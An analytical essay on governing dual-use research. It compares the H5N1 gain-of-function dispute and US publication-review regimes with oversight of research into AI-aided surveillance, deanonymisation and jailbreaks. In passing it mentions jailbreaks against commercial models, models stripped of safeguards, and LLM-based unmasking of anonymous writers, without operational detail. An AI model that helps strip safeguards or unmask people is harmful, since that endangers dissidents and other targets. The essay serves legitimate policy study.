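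The 2026 policy addresses one of these complaints by dropping the agent list, but this makes the opposite error more likely. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter oversight, worries that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects to the breadth of the policy's categories.

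Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much material of this kind is already public. They took 52,713 papers from bioRxiv, where biologists post work before peer review, and narrowed them to 2,361 by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens. An AI model, GPT-4.1, scored the 1,000 most recent of these from zero to five on 17 criteria, and 232 averaged at least three on one or more criteria.

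The study flagged 23% of a group of papers that already contained the suspicious terms. If the other papers in that group are similar, the method would flag about 1% of the whole collection. That figure depends on which model scores the papers. The average score across all the criteria was 1.16 with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with gpt-oss-120b. When GPT-4.1 scored the same papers three times, its scores were consistent enough for even tentative conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria.

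Sharma and colleagues did not check the scores against expert judgements on a large scale or read the papers' methods sections, where the most usable detail would be. They also could not tell from an abstract whether a committee had reviewed the project. The study is reasonable evidence that sensitive topics appear openly on bioRxiv, but it does not show that oversight failed or that any of the papers would help an attacker.

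### Applying DURC to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who study the ethics of technology at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, want to extend the DURC framework to research on large language models. They argue that these models are becoming cheap to build and adapt, so more people can misuse them, and that existing tests will not anticipate every misuse. They mention illegitimate surveillance and censorship among the possible misuses.

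Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that the method can carry over to software, even though pathogens exist in nature and software is a human product. They point out that the altered H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature either, and biologists still treated them as DURC. Grinbaum and Adomaitis then rewrite the seven biological effects for language models. For example, resistance to vaccines becomes the failure of tools for detecting AI-generated text, and a wider range of hosts becomes a wider range of people who can afford to misuse a model.

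The second of these comparisons is strained, because host range is about which victims a virus can infect, while a model's price affects who can use it. A larger problem is that almost any capable language model meets most of the rewritten criteria. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this, concluding that research on language models and generative AI as a whole can count as DURC. That may suit their purpose, which is partly to make politicians and the public take the technology seriously. But a committee deciding which of 20 proposals need oversight must have criteria that some of them don't meet.

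The paper acknowledges other weaknesses in biology's approach. Earlier biosecurity guidance asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", which is hard to apply to an actual experiment. Oversight of dual-use research of concern (DURC) also depends mainly on the government's power to withhold research funding, and the companies that build language models rely little on it. The paper's first recommendation is to test models for deliberate abuse and publish the results alongside the model. For surveillance research, this leaves open how much of the results researchers can safely publish.

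### A trial list for surveillance and coercion

An agent list for this field would naturally include face and voice recognition, tools for intercepting calls, phone location records and AI models without safeguards. It would have covered Lakana 360, the Malian intelligence platform. It might not have covered the deanonymisation method of Lermen and colleagues, which relies on ordinary uses of a commercial model. It would not have covered the disguised Iranian browser extension either, because writing one takes only ordinary programming skills. Adding those skills to the list would put most computer science research under oversight.

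Participants in the National Academies' 2025 workshop faced a milder version of this problem in computational biology. They compared general-purpose AI tools to a 3D printer, which can make a gun even though it wasn't designed to, and concluded that reviewers can't judge such tools by their stated purpose alone.

The effects are easier to adapt. Here is one possible version, with examples of legitimate work that each effect would also cover.

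| Effect in the 2026 biology policy | Equivalent for surveillance and coercion | Legitimate work it also covers |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the agent more harmful | Makes people easier to identify, locate or pressure | Finding missing persons |
| Disrupts immunity or vaccines | Defeats a protection people rely on, such as a pseudonym | Testing whether the protection works |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Hides an operation from its targets or from the company supplying the model | Privacy tools for dissidents |
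| Spreads or survives more easily | Makes it cheap enough to watch many more people | Faster translation and document search |
| Infects new hosts or tissues | Extends monitoring to new languages, platforms or groups | Better AI for neglected languages |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Finds people who are open to pressure because of debt, isolation or family ties | Directing welfare or counselling to those who need it |
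| Recreates an extinct agent | Rebuilds a surveillance system that a government had abandoned | Historical research on secret police |

The list covers real abuses. The operation against Uyghurs in Syria would meet the sixth description, and Lakana 360 would meet the second, because changing SIM cards does not defeat its voice recognition. But the right-hand column also includes much of the work that protects people from surveillance. The third description, for example, applies equally to an app that hides an activist's messages from the police and to software that helps the police avoid detection by the activist.

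Biologists can decide which research needs oversight more easily because a more transmissible virus is dangerous whoever holds it, and it can escape by accident. A method for identifying anonymous writers is harmful mainly when an organisation can act on the names. Reviewers could narrow the list of studies needing oversight by asking researchers to specify a likely user, the data and legal powers that user already has, and what the study would add. A method for unmasking exiles would usually raise more concern than one for unmasking people at home, whom a government can often already identify with its existing data and powers.

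This takes more political judgement than biological review usually does. The US policy partly avoids such judgements by relying on lists of foreign countries and institutions "of concern", which the Director of National Intelligence helps maintain. But a government is unlikely to put its own police on such a list.

Biology also has physical checkpoints. Someone who designs a dangerous organism on a computer still needs materials, a laboratory and the skill to make it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, although the new US screening policy covers only federal grantees (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). In surveillance, the main barriers after publication are access to data and the power to act on it, and a security service already has both.

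The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational biology unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Its restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make or modify an actual organism. Surveillance research rarely has such a step, since a working program is already the finished tool. Researchers or companies can still control a few things, including helpful-only models, sensitive datasets and the working code from a study.

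Many of the researchers would also fall outside a system based on federal grants. Anthropic and 10a Labs are companies, and Lermen and colleagues obtained their ethics approval in Zurich. The 2026 biology policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science money to check their privately funded projects as well. That requirement would work for many American universities, but a company that takes no grants would lose little by ignoring it. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require new legislation.

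Automated screening, as in the bioRxiv study, might be an easy way to find studies that nobody submitted for review, but Sharma and colleagues warn that others could misuse their tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is greater for research on AI-aided surveillance and coercion, because a security service could use a ranked list of the most worrying papers to decide which methods to read first and which researchers to watch.

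### Context instead of a list

Sam Weiss Evans, who studies the governance of security and science, doubts that lists can identify which research needs oversight, even in biology. His 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *When All Research Is Dual Use*, begins with a drug company whose researchers used AI to predict whether molecules would be toxic. An invitation to a security conference prompted them to search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, the system proposed 40,000 that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers had never thought about this use of their work, and a list of pathogens would not have alerted them to it.

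Evans argues that all research is inherently dual-use and that new dangers are most likely to appear where nobody is looking for them. He would keep lists for known threats but pay much more attention to the setting in which people produce and use knowledge. Reviewers should ask whose security and liberty the rules protect, and should include people from groups that have often borne the harm.

Evans's approach suits surveillance better than an agent list does. A Uyghur exile or a journalist who has been followed may notice that a detail could expose someone even if it looks harmless to a panel of computer scientists. The approach is less useful for deciding what needs review. If all research is dual-use, a committee still has to choose which projects to spend its limited time on, and Evans proposes experiments in governance rather than a threshold. Judging by context also gives reviewers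 more discretion, which a ministry could use to block a study of its own police.

Parts of the biological procedure would be useful even without a satisfactory list. Assessing a project before it begins gives researchers a chance to change the design, for instance by testing a tool on volunteers instead of real dissidents. If they also plan publication at that stage, they decide what to withhold before they have striking results to announce. An annual check makes sense too, because a method that barely works with one model may work well with the next.

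The rule about stopping when a project becomes more dangerous than expected may be the most valuable. In the experiment by Lermen and colleagues on scientists' interviews, a similar rule would have required the researchers to pause and consult a committee after the first apparent match. The biological version also requires a report to the federal funding agency within 24 hours. If the finding is a method of unmasking people, a government that wants to use it could learn of it before anyone has warned the people at risk.

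## What did the gain-of-function dispute settle?

The dispute began when the US government asked whether to withhold parts of two bird flu papers that had already been submitted to journals. By the end, people widely agreed that such questions should be raised before an experiment starts. They did not settle how dangerous the experiments were, or how to share a sensitive result with only some readers. Much of the argument was about laboratory accidents, which matter less for research on AI models unless a study leaves behind a working tool.

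### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Two teams set out to learn whether it could. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam genetically altered the virus, while Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin and Tokyo combined H5N1 with an H1N1 flu virus. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, both worked under the same NIH grant. Both produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people.

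In late 2011 the government asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, to review the two manuscripts. The board unanimously advised the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone reproduce the viruses. It wanted to warn health officials that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. According to the NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the editors agreed to consider omitting the details only if flu researchers and surveillance teams could still get the full data.

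Officials never found a way to arrange that. A year later the board wrote that the choice was still between open publication and heavy restriction, such as classification. The law was little help with anything in between. The National Academies explain that the public can request unclassified research data held by a federal agency unless an exemption applies. If an agency decides the withheld details should not leave the country, a researcher may need an export licence to share them with a foreigner. Yet one of the teams was Dutch, and many of the intended readers worked in countries where the virus was circulating.

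The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. Fouchier had clarified that his airborne virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections. The majority thought that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term and that knowing the mutations might help disease surveillance. They also feared that withholding health information would damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would immediately help an attacker, and that existing disease surveillance could make little use of it.

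It is hard to tell how much the new evidence changed minds and how much the board had run out of alternatives. The director of NIH had told members that they had no authority to redact manuscripts. According to the National Academies, a World Health Organization meeting had already recommended full publication once biosecurity and communication issues had been addressed. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that board member Michael Osterholm complained that the decision "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". By June 2017, no federal agency had reported using voluntary redaction to manage a project under the 2012 policy on dual-use research.

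### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

In 2014 federal laboratories shipped live anthrax that they believed was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. None of these incidents involved enhancing a virus, but they drew attention to what an accident with an enhanced virus could do. That October the government stopped funding work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause initially affected 18 of the more than 250 NIH projects with one of these viruses in the title. During the pause, the government commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from Gryphon Scientific and asked the NSABB for recommendations.

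The dispute led to a review framework, which the health department adopted in December 2017. Gerald Epstein, a former White House biosecurity official, describes it in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). If a project was likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, reviewers from outside the funding agency assessed it against eight criteria. The criteria included whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a less risky method could answer the question equally well, and whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein considers the last of these the most important, because research on a pathogen that would probably never arise outside the laboratory creates the very danger it is meant to prevent.

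In seven years, reviewers examined four projects under the framework. They approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet 63 of the 361 biosafety professionals who answered a survey question said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein still concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research escaped review.

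### Two estimates of the danger

In December 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied the rate of accidental infection among workers in US high-containment laboratories by the chance that one infection would spread worldwide. Fouchier replied the next month in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, using the same infection records but adjusting for his own laboratory's precautions.

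| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of infection at work | 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year | No viral infections in 70,000 person-years, so below 0.0014% per person-year |
| Reduction for precautions | None | Tenfold for sealed cabinets, protective equipment and training; about threefold for vaccination; fivefold for antiviral drugs |
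| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | The same range, cut 100-fold because treated workers shed less virus, 100-fold for quarantine and twofold because the virus spreads less well |
| Result | 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year | Less than once in 33 billion years, for a laboratory with ten workers |

To estimate how many people might die, Lipsitch and Inglesby then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. Those figures give roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, although their paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion. They multiplied deaths by probability to get an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The range is wide mostly because of the death rate, which nobody can know before a new strain appears.

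The two probability estimates differ by a factor of millions, mainly because Fouchier multiplied several large reductions together. He acknowledged that nobody had measured how well individual precautions work and that the tenfold figure was an assumption, though he considered it conservative. In their reply (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the figure arbitrary. They also argued that the original infection rate already reflected vaccination and prompt treatment at many laboratories, so Fouchier had counted those benefits twice. They estimated from clinical data that vaccination and antivirals would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

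The absence of viral infections also doesn't show that the true rate is far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's starting figure. By a standard statistical rule that they cite, seeing no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to three in 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is barely below that figure. The upper limit would be higher if only some of those laboratories handled viruses.

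Fouchier's calculation also assumes that the virus stays in his laboratory until it infects a trained, vaccinated worker. But in recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent dangerous material elsewhere, believing it was harmless. If the yearly chance of such a mistake were one in a million, and one mistake in a thousand started an outbreak, outbreaks would still be about 33 times as frequent as Fouchier calculated.

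Fouchier was right that his facility was much safer than an ordinary high-containment laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that their figures might overstate the risk there. But his final number is more precise than anyone's knowledge of human error could justify. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in this kind of US research would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. This estimate covers the whole country, so it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but it is still far above Fouchier's.

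Policy depended greatly on which estimate of laboratory infections an official believed. Klotz (2015) calculated the chance that at least one infection would escape into the community from 30 laboratories over a period that works out to ten years. The chance was 45% using the official infection data and 0.03% using Fouchier's analysis.

### Surveillance, vaccines and safer experiments

Defenders of the experiments said the mutations gave health officials warning signs to look for in wild viruses. CDC experts reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding some of these mutations in H5N1 samples there. The NSABB majority thought the results could also help governments choose strains for vaccines and decide how much vaccine to stockpile. Fouchier argued that the next flu pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, because natural ones had occurred about every 30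 years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the warning signs worked. A mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes, and the strain behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance, so nobody could show that the warning signs improved predictions. CDC's use of them does not show that it acted on the right viruses.

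The critics also asked what else the money and effort could achieve. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) applied the rule, from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments, that researchers should risk human life only for benefits that safer means cannot provide. Casadevall and Shenk suggested developing safer experimental systems that could give comparable information. However, some defenders valued the ferret studies most for proving that a few mutations were enough to make H5N1 airborne in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that only such an experiment could prove this, but replied that the proof had made no visible difference to policy, since some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine.

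Fouchier also argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that this weakened the case for the research too. If only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but three out of four alarms based on their mutations would be false. Similarly, if an AI researcher says that a surveillance tool is harmless because the test conditions were artificial, the test is also weak evidence that real dissidents are in danger.

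### What carries over to AI research

When the NSABB reviewed the H5N1 papers, researchers had already made the viruses, and the only remaining choice was what to publish. The National Academies later concluded that intervening early is likely to be more effective than intervening at publication. The case for early review is at least as strong in AI, where researchers often post papers online before any journal editor sees them.

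The duty to look for a less dangerous design applies well to research on AI-aided surveillance and coercion. Researchers could describe the safest study that would answer their question and, if they propose a riskier one, explain why the safer one is not enough. Reviewers would also have to check that the safer study still answers the question. Testing deanonymisation on Hacker News users was weak in this respect because those users were not hiding.

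The criterion about credible pandemics is also useful. Its equivalent would favour studies of methods that security services already use or could soon adopt. Hussain and Vincent, for example, based their requests on documented surveillance systems. The criterion is harder to apply here, though. A security service may adopt a method precisely because researchers invented it and showed that it worked, whereas a flu virus evolves regardless of what researchers publish.

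The NSABB's first proposal, to publish the result and withhold the method, may be easier to carry out in AI than it was for H5N1. Health officials in many countries had a use for the mutations, but a jailbreak's exact wording is mainly useful to the company that can block it, so researchers can send it to that company without building an international system for vetting readers. Private disclosure does not help with a technique such as deanonymisation, which no single company can fix. Publishing the result also shows that the method is possible, which may be enough for a well-resourced agency to work it out.

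### Dangerous knowledge and dangerous artefacts

A virus can infect a laboratory worker unnoticed and spread without anyone intending it, whereas a finding about an AI model spreads only when someone publishes, leaks or carelessly shares it. Infection rates and containment levels therefore have no equivalent for the finding. The relevant risk is that readers will deliberately misuse it. Lipsitch and Inglesby did not try to calculate the risk of deliberate misuse, but Gryphon judged it to be about as serious as the risk of accidents for enhanced viruses.

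This difference weakens the case for a general pause on AI misuse research. The strongest argument for the 2014 pause was that an experiment could endanger the public even if nobody published the results. A confidential test of whether a chatbot will help track protesters creates little danger of that kind.

Some studies, however, produce dangerous artefacts as well as dangerous knowledge, such as a model with its safeguards removed, a working surveillance program or a file of real people whom an AI agent has identified. These can get out even if no one decides to publish them. A researcher might share a dataset believing it is anonymous, much as CDC staff sent out live samples they thought were harmless. Theft is also easier to miss than with a physical sample, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Unlike a virus, the file cannot spread by itself, and someone still has to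 use it.

Researchers should guard an artefact more carefully the more it would add to what is already available. Another modified copy of a small open-weight model adds little when thousands are already online, but a helpful-only version of a company's strongest model could add a great deal. A list of unmasked exiles may be the most dangerous, because a security service could act on it immediately. Researchers can reduce the danger by testing the parts of a system separately, keeping sensitive files offline and deleting them when the study ends, preferably before publication, since potential thieves will learn from the paper that the files exist.

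Knowledge and artefacts are harder to separate in software than in biology, because published code may already be a working tool. One of the NSABB's tests for restricting H5N1 research was whether misuse would require little or no extra information and only readily available expertise and materials. Under that test, reviewers would once have had little reason to restrict a general description of a surveillance system, because building the system took a team of engineers. As the Malian case shows, one person with a capable model can now do much of that work, so reviewers can't assume that leaving out the code will prevent others from building the tool.

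### What remained unresolved

Neither side persuaded the other about how to weigh an uncertain benefit against a small chance of catastrophe. After its split vote, the NSABB acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". Years of argument and a commissioned assessment narrowed the range of plausible risks but did not produce an agreed threshold. COVID-19 did not settle the dispute either. Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, thought that the pandemic supported some arguments on each side and cast doubt on others. Epstein wrote in 2025 that there was still no definitive evidence showing whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory.

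Even the meaning of "gain-of-function" remained in dispute. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded such research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied it. Epstein attributes this quarrel to their different definitions, since Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful and Fauci meant work that required review under the 2017 framework. Terms such as "surveillance research" could cause similar disputes if a rule used them without specifying which studies they covered.

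The dispute also left open who should decide when risky work can resume. Flu researchers voluntarily paused their H5N1 transmission experiments in January 2012 and ended the pause themselves a year later. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that the HIV researcher Simon Wain-Hobson objected that the decision did not reflect the views of funders, governments or international organisations. Government review partly addressed this objection, but outsiders could not easily check it. In 2020, Inglesby and Lipsitch's *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* still called for officials to publish their reviews in advance and for countries to agree on a common approach.

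## What happens when the reviewer is a government that could use the findings?

A security service may well want a better way to identify anonymous critics, and it could be among the first to read about one if its government reviews such research before publication. By contrast, the government that reviewed the bird flu papers had no use for a virus that spread more easily. The United States has tried several kinds of publication review since the 1940s, and their history shows how much a government can hold back, for how long, and who can challenge it.

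### The Progressive case

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule applies even to someone who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Ordinary classification applies only when an official decides to classify information that the government owns, produces or controls.

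The 1954 act also lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance. In 1979 it did so against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. When the Department of Energy saw his article, it objected and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication.

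Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb by following the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He considered a wrongful ban on publication less serious than a mistake that contributed to nuclear war. Much of the government's evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances, but Morland and the editors declined them because a clearance would have restricted what they could write. The lawyers therefore couldn't discuss parts of the case with their clients.

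The ban lasted about six months. During that time a researcher found a report with similar details on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified the report by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional.

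The government already had hydrogen bombs, so the review in this case gave it no new technical knowledge. But a surveillance method that academics have just invented may be new to the agency that reviews it.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, and it also protects the US government's own communications. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods, which could make the NSA's interception more difficult. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that a planned conference on cryptography might violate arms export rules, but the conference went ahead.

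The following year George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors from disclosing their inventions, even those developed without government money. The government withdrew the order after his university and the press protested.

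The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, proposed a voluntary scheme. Authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication, and the agency would request changes and explain them as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could turn to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from nominees of the National Academy of Sciences. Authors could still publish whatever they liked. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing against any restraint.

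The committee gave authors a second opinion from people the NSA hadn't chosen. But the NSA still read each paper first and could learn from it even if it requested no changes. The scheme also depended on goodwill. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, but someone with a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

### Prepublication review of former intelligence staff

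Under the strictest scheme, employees of the CIA and several other agencies sign agreements to submit their writing on intelligence matters for review, usually for life. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information.

Courts have strongly supported these agreements. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified. In 1980 the Supreme Court still ordered him to hand over his earnings from the book, because he had broken his promise to let the agency review it first.

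Authors complain of long delays and unpredictable cuts. Mark Fallon, a former military investigator, had objected to the torture of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and wrote a book about it. The review took more than seven months and resulted in over 100 redactions. The CIA cut large parts of a 2011 memoir by Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent who criticised its interrogations, and allowed most of the cut material to appear nine years later. In both cases the government was reviewing accounts of its own abuses. Some of the cuts may have protected real secrets, but outsiders couldn't tell which ones.

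Fallon and four other former officials sued in 2019, arguing that the rules were vague and gave reviewers too much discretion. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021, relying on the Snepp decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In 2020, a career official finished reviewing a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. The White House then had a political appointee review it again, and the government asked a court to stop publication. The judge criticised Bolton for going ahead without written approval but refused to block the book because hundreds of thousands of copies had already shipped.

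Most researchers who study AI-aided surveillance have never signed an agreement that requires government permission to write about the subject. But an evaluator who accepts a security clearance to test a model may have to sign one, and could need that permission for decades.

### Open research and secret software flaws

In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which made it the default for universities that the results of fundamental research remain unrestricted as far as possible. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work. Agencies were to consider classification before they awarded a grant, so that scientists would know the terms from the start.

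This default would protect most academic studies of unsafeguarded models from informal demands for secrecy, but it has two large gaps. It covers federally funded research, so it offers little protection to a company that tests its own model and keeps the results private. It also leaves other laws in force, including export controls and the Atomic Energy Act.

Agencies also discover things they would rather use than publish. When a US agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer so that the flaw can be fixed, or keep it secret and use it to break into computers. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, the agency submits the flaw to a board of officials from departments that include Defense, Justice, State, Commerce and Homeland Security. The board, for which the NSA provides the secretariat, weighs the flaw's value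 for intelligence and law enforcement against the danger to everyone who uses the software.

A government that keeps a flaw secret so it can use it may leave others open to serious harm. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before it warned the company. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the next month a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers that lacked the fix in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

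The board at least includes departments that have reasons to favour disclosure. But it has no member from outside government, and agencies can keep some flaws out of the process, for example because of an agreement with a foreign partner. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but it did not report how many it kept secret.

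China's rules give the state a more direct claim to security findings. Since September 2021, companies have had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and researchers generally may not publish details before a fix is available. In 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and said it suspected the rule had contributed. The timing is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't show which flaws came from the mandatory reports.

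### The cryptography pause of 2026

In late 2026 the NSA resumed its old dispute with cryptographers, this time over discoveries made with AI. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. On December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop such research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). It wanted any further work left to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

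Two days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement, which did not mention a pause. They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and had restricted access to the findings. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected.

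*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that Google had also paused its work and that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. They said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and would give the agency the first look at significant code-breaking findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. On December 8, the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said it was helping to protect the companies from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

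In all of these accounts, the government learned of the weaknesses before the public did and influenced what the companies disclosed. The evidence for a complete halt is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. On November 30, Anthropic also published research on another kind of encryption, though it may have finished that work earlier.

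The companies had a good reason to tell the government early, because its own systems rely on the affected cryptography and replacing it takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Openness had been easier in July, when less was at stake. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use.

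But the NSA is also the agency most likely to want a weakness in other people's encryption. Journalists and dissidents use encryption to keep their messages from governments. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows exactly which systems the new findings affect. An agency that saw the findings first could read intercepted messages, including old ones it had stored, until users changed systems. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this with the 2026 findings. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

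The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts part of the government's case. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but she objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and in her view nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement cites her argument with approval. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

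Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast, saying it was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". He also called encryption a somewhat special case because the state's interest in it is so strong. Even if he is right, that would not justify giving the NSA the same authority over research into how governments track their critics.

### Early access to AI models

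The US government also wants early access to the models themselves. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine their most advanced models. Defense One (2026) reports that the government can have access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, in consultation with other agencies, and classified tests measure the models' hacking abilities.

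The order rules out a mandatory licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, not a formal test. If so, a finding about a failed safeguard led the government to take a product away from all its users, with no published standard for when it would do so again.

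Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to other companies, so the framework is voluntary only in name. The Center is a liberal advocacy group that often criticizes the administration, but the sequence of events supports its point, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products has a strong reason to agree to a request.

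The administration finished the framework around August 1 but did not publish it. Only the participating companies can see the details, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

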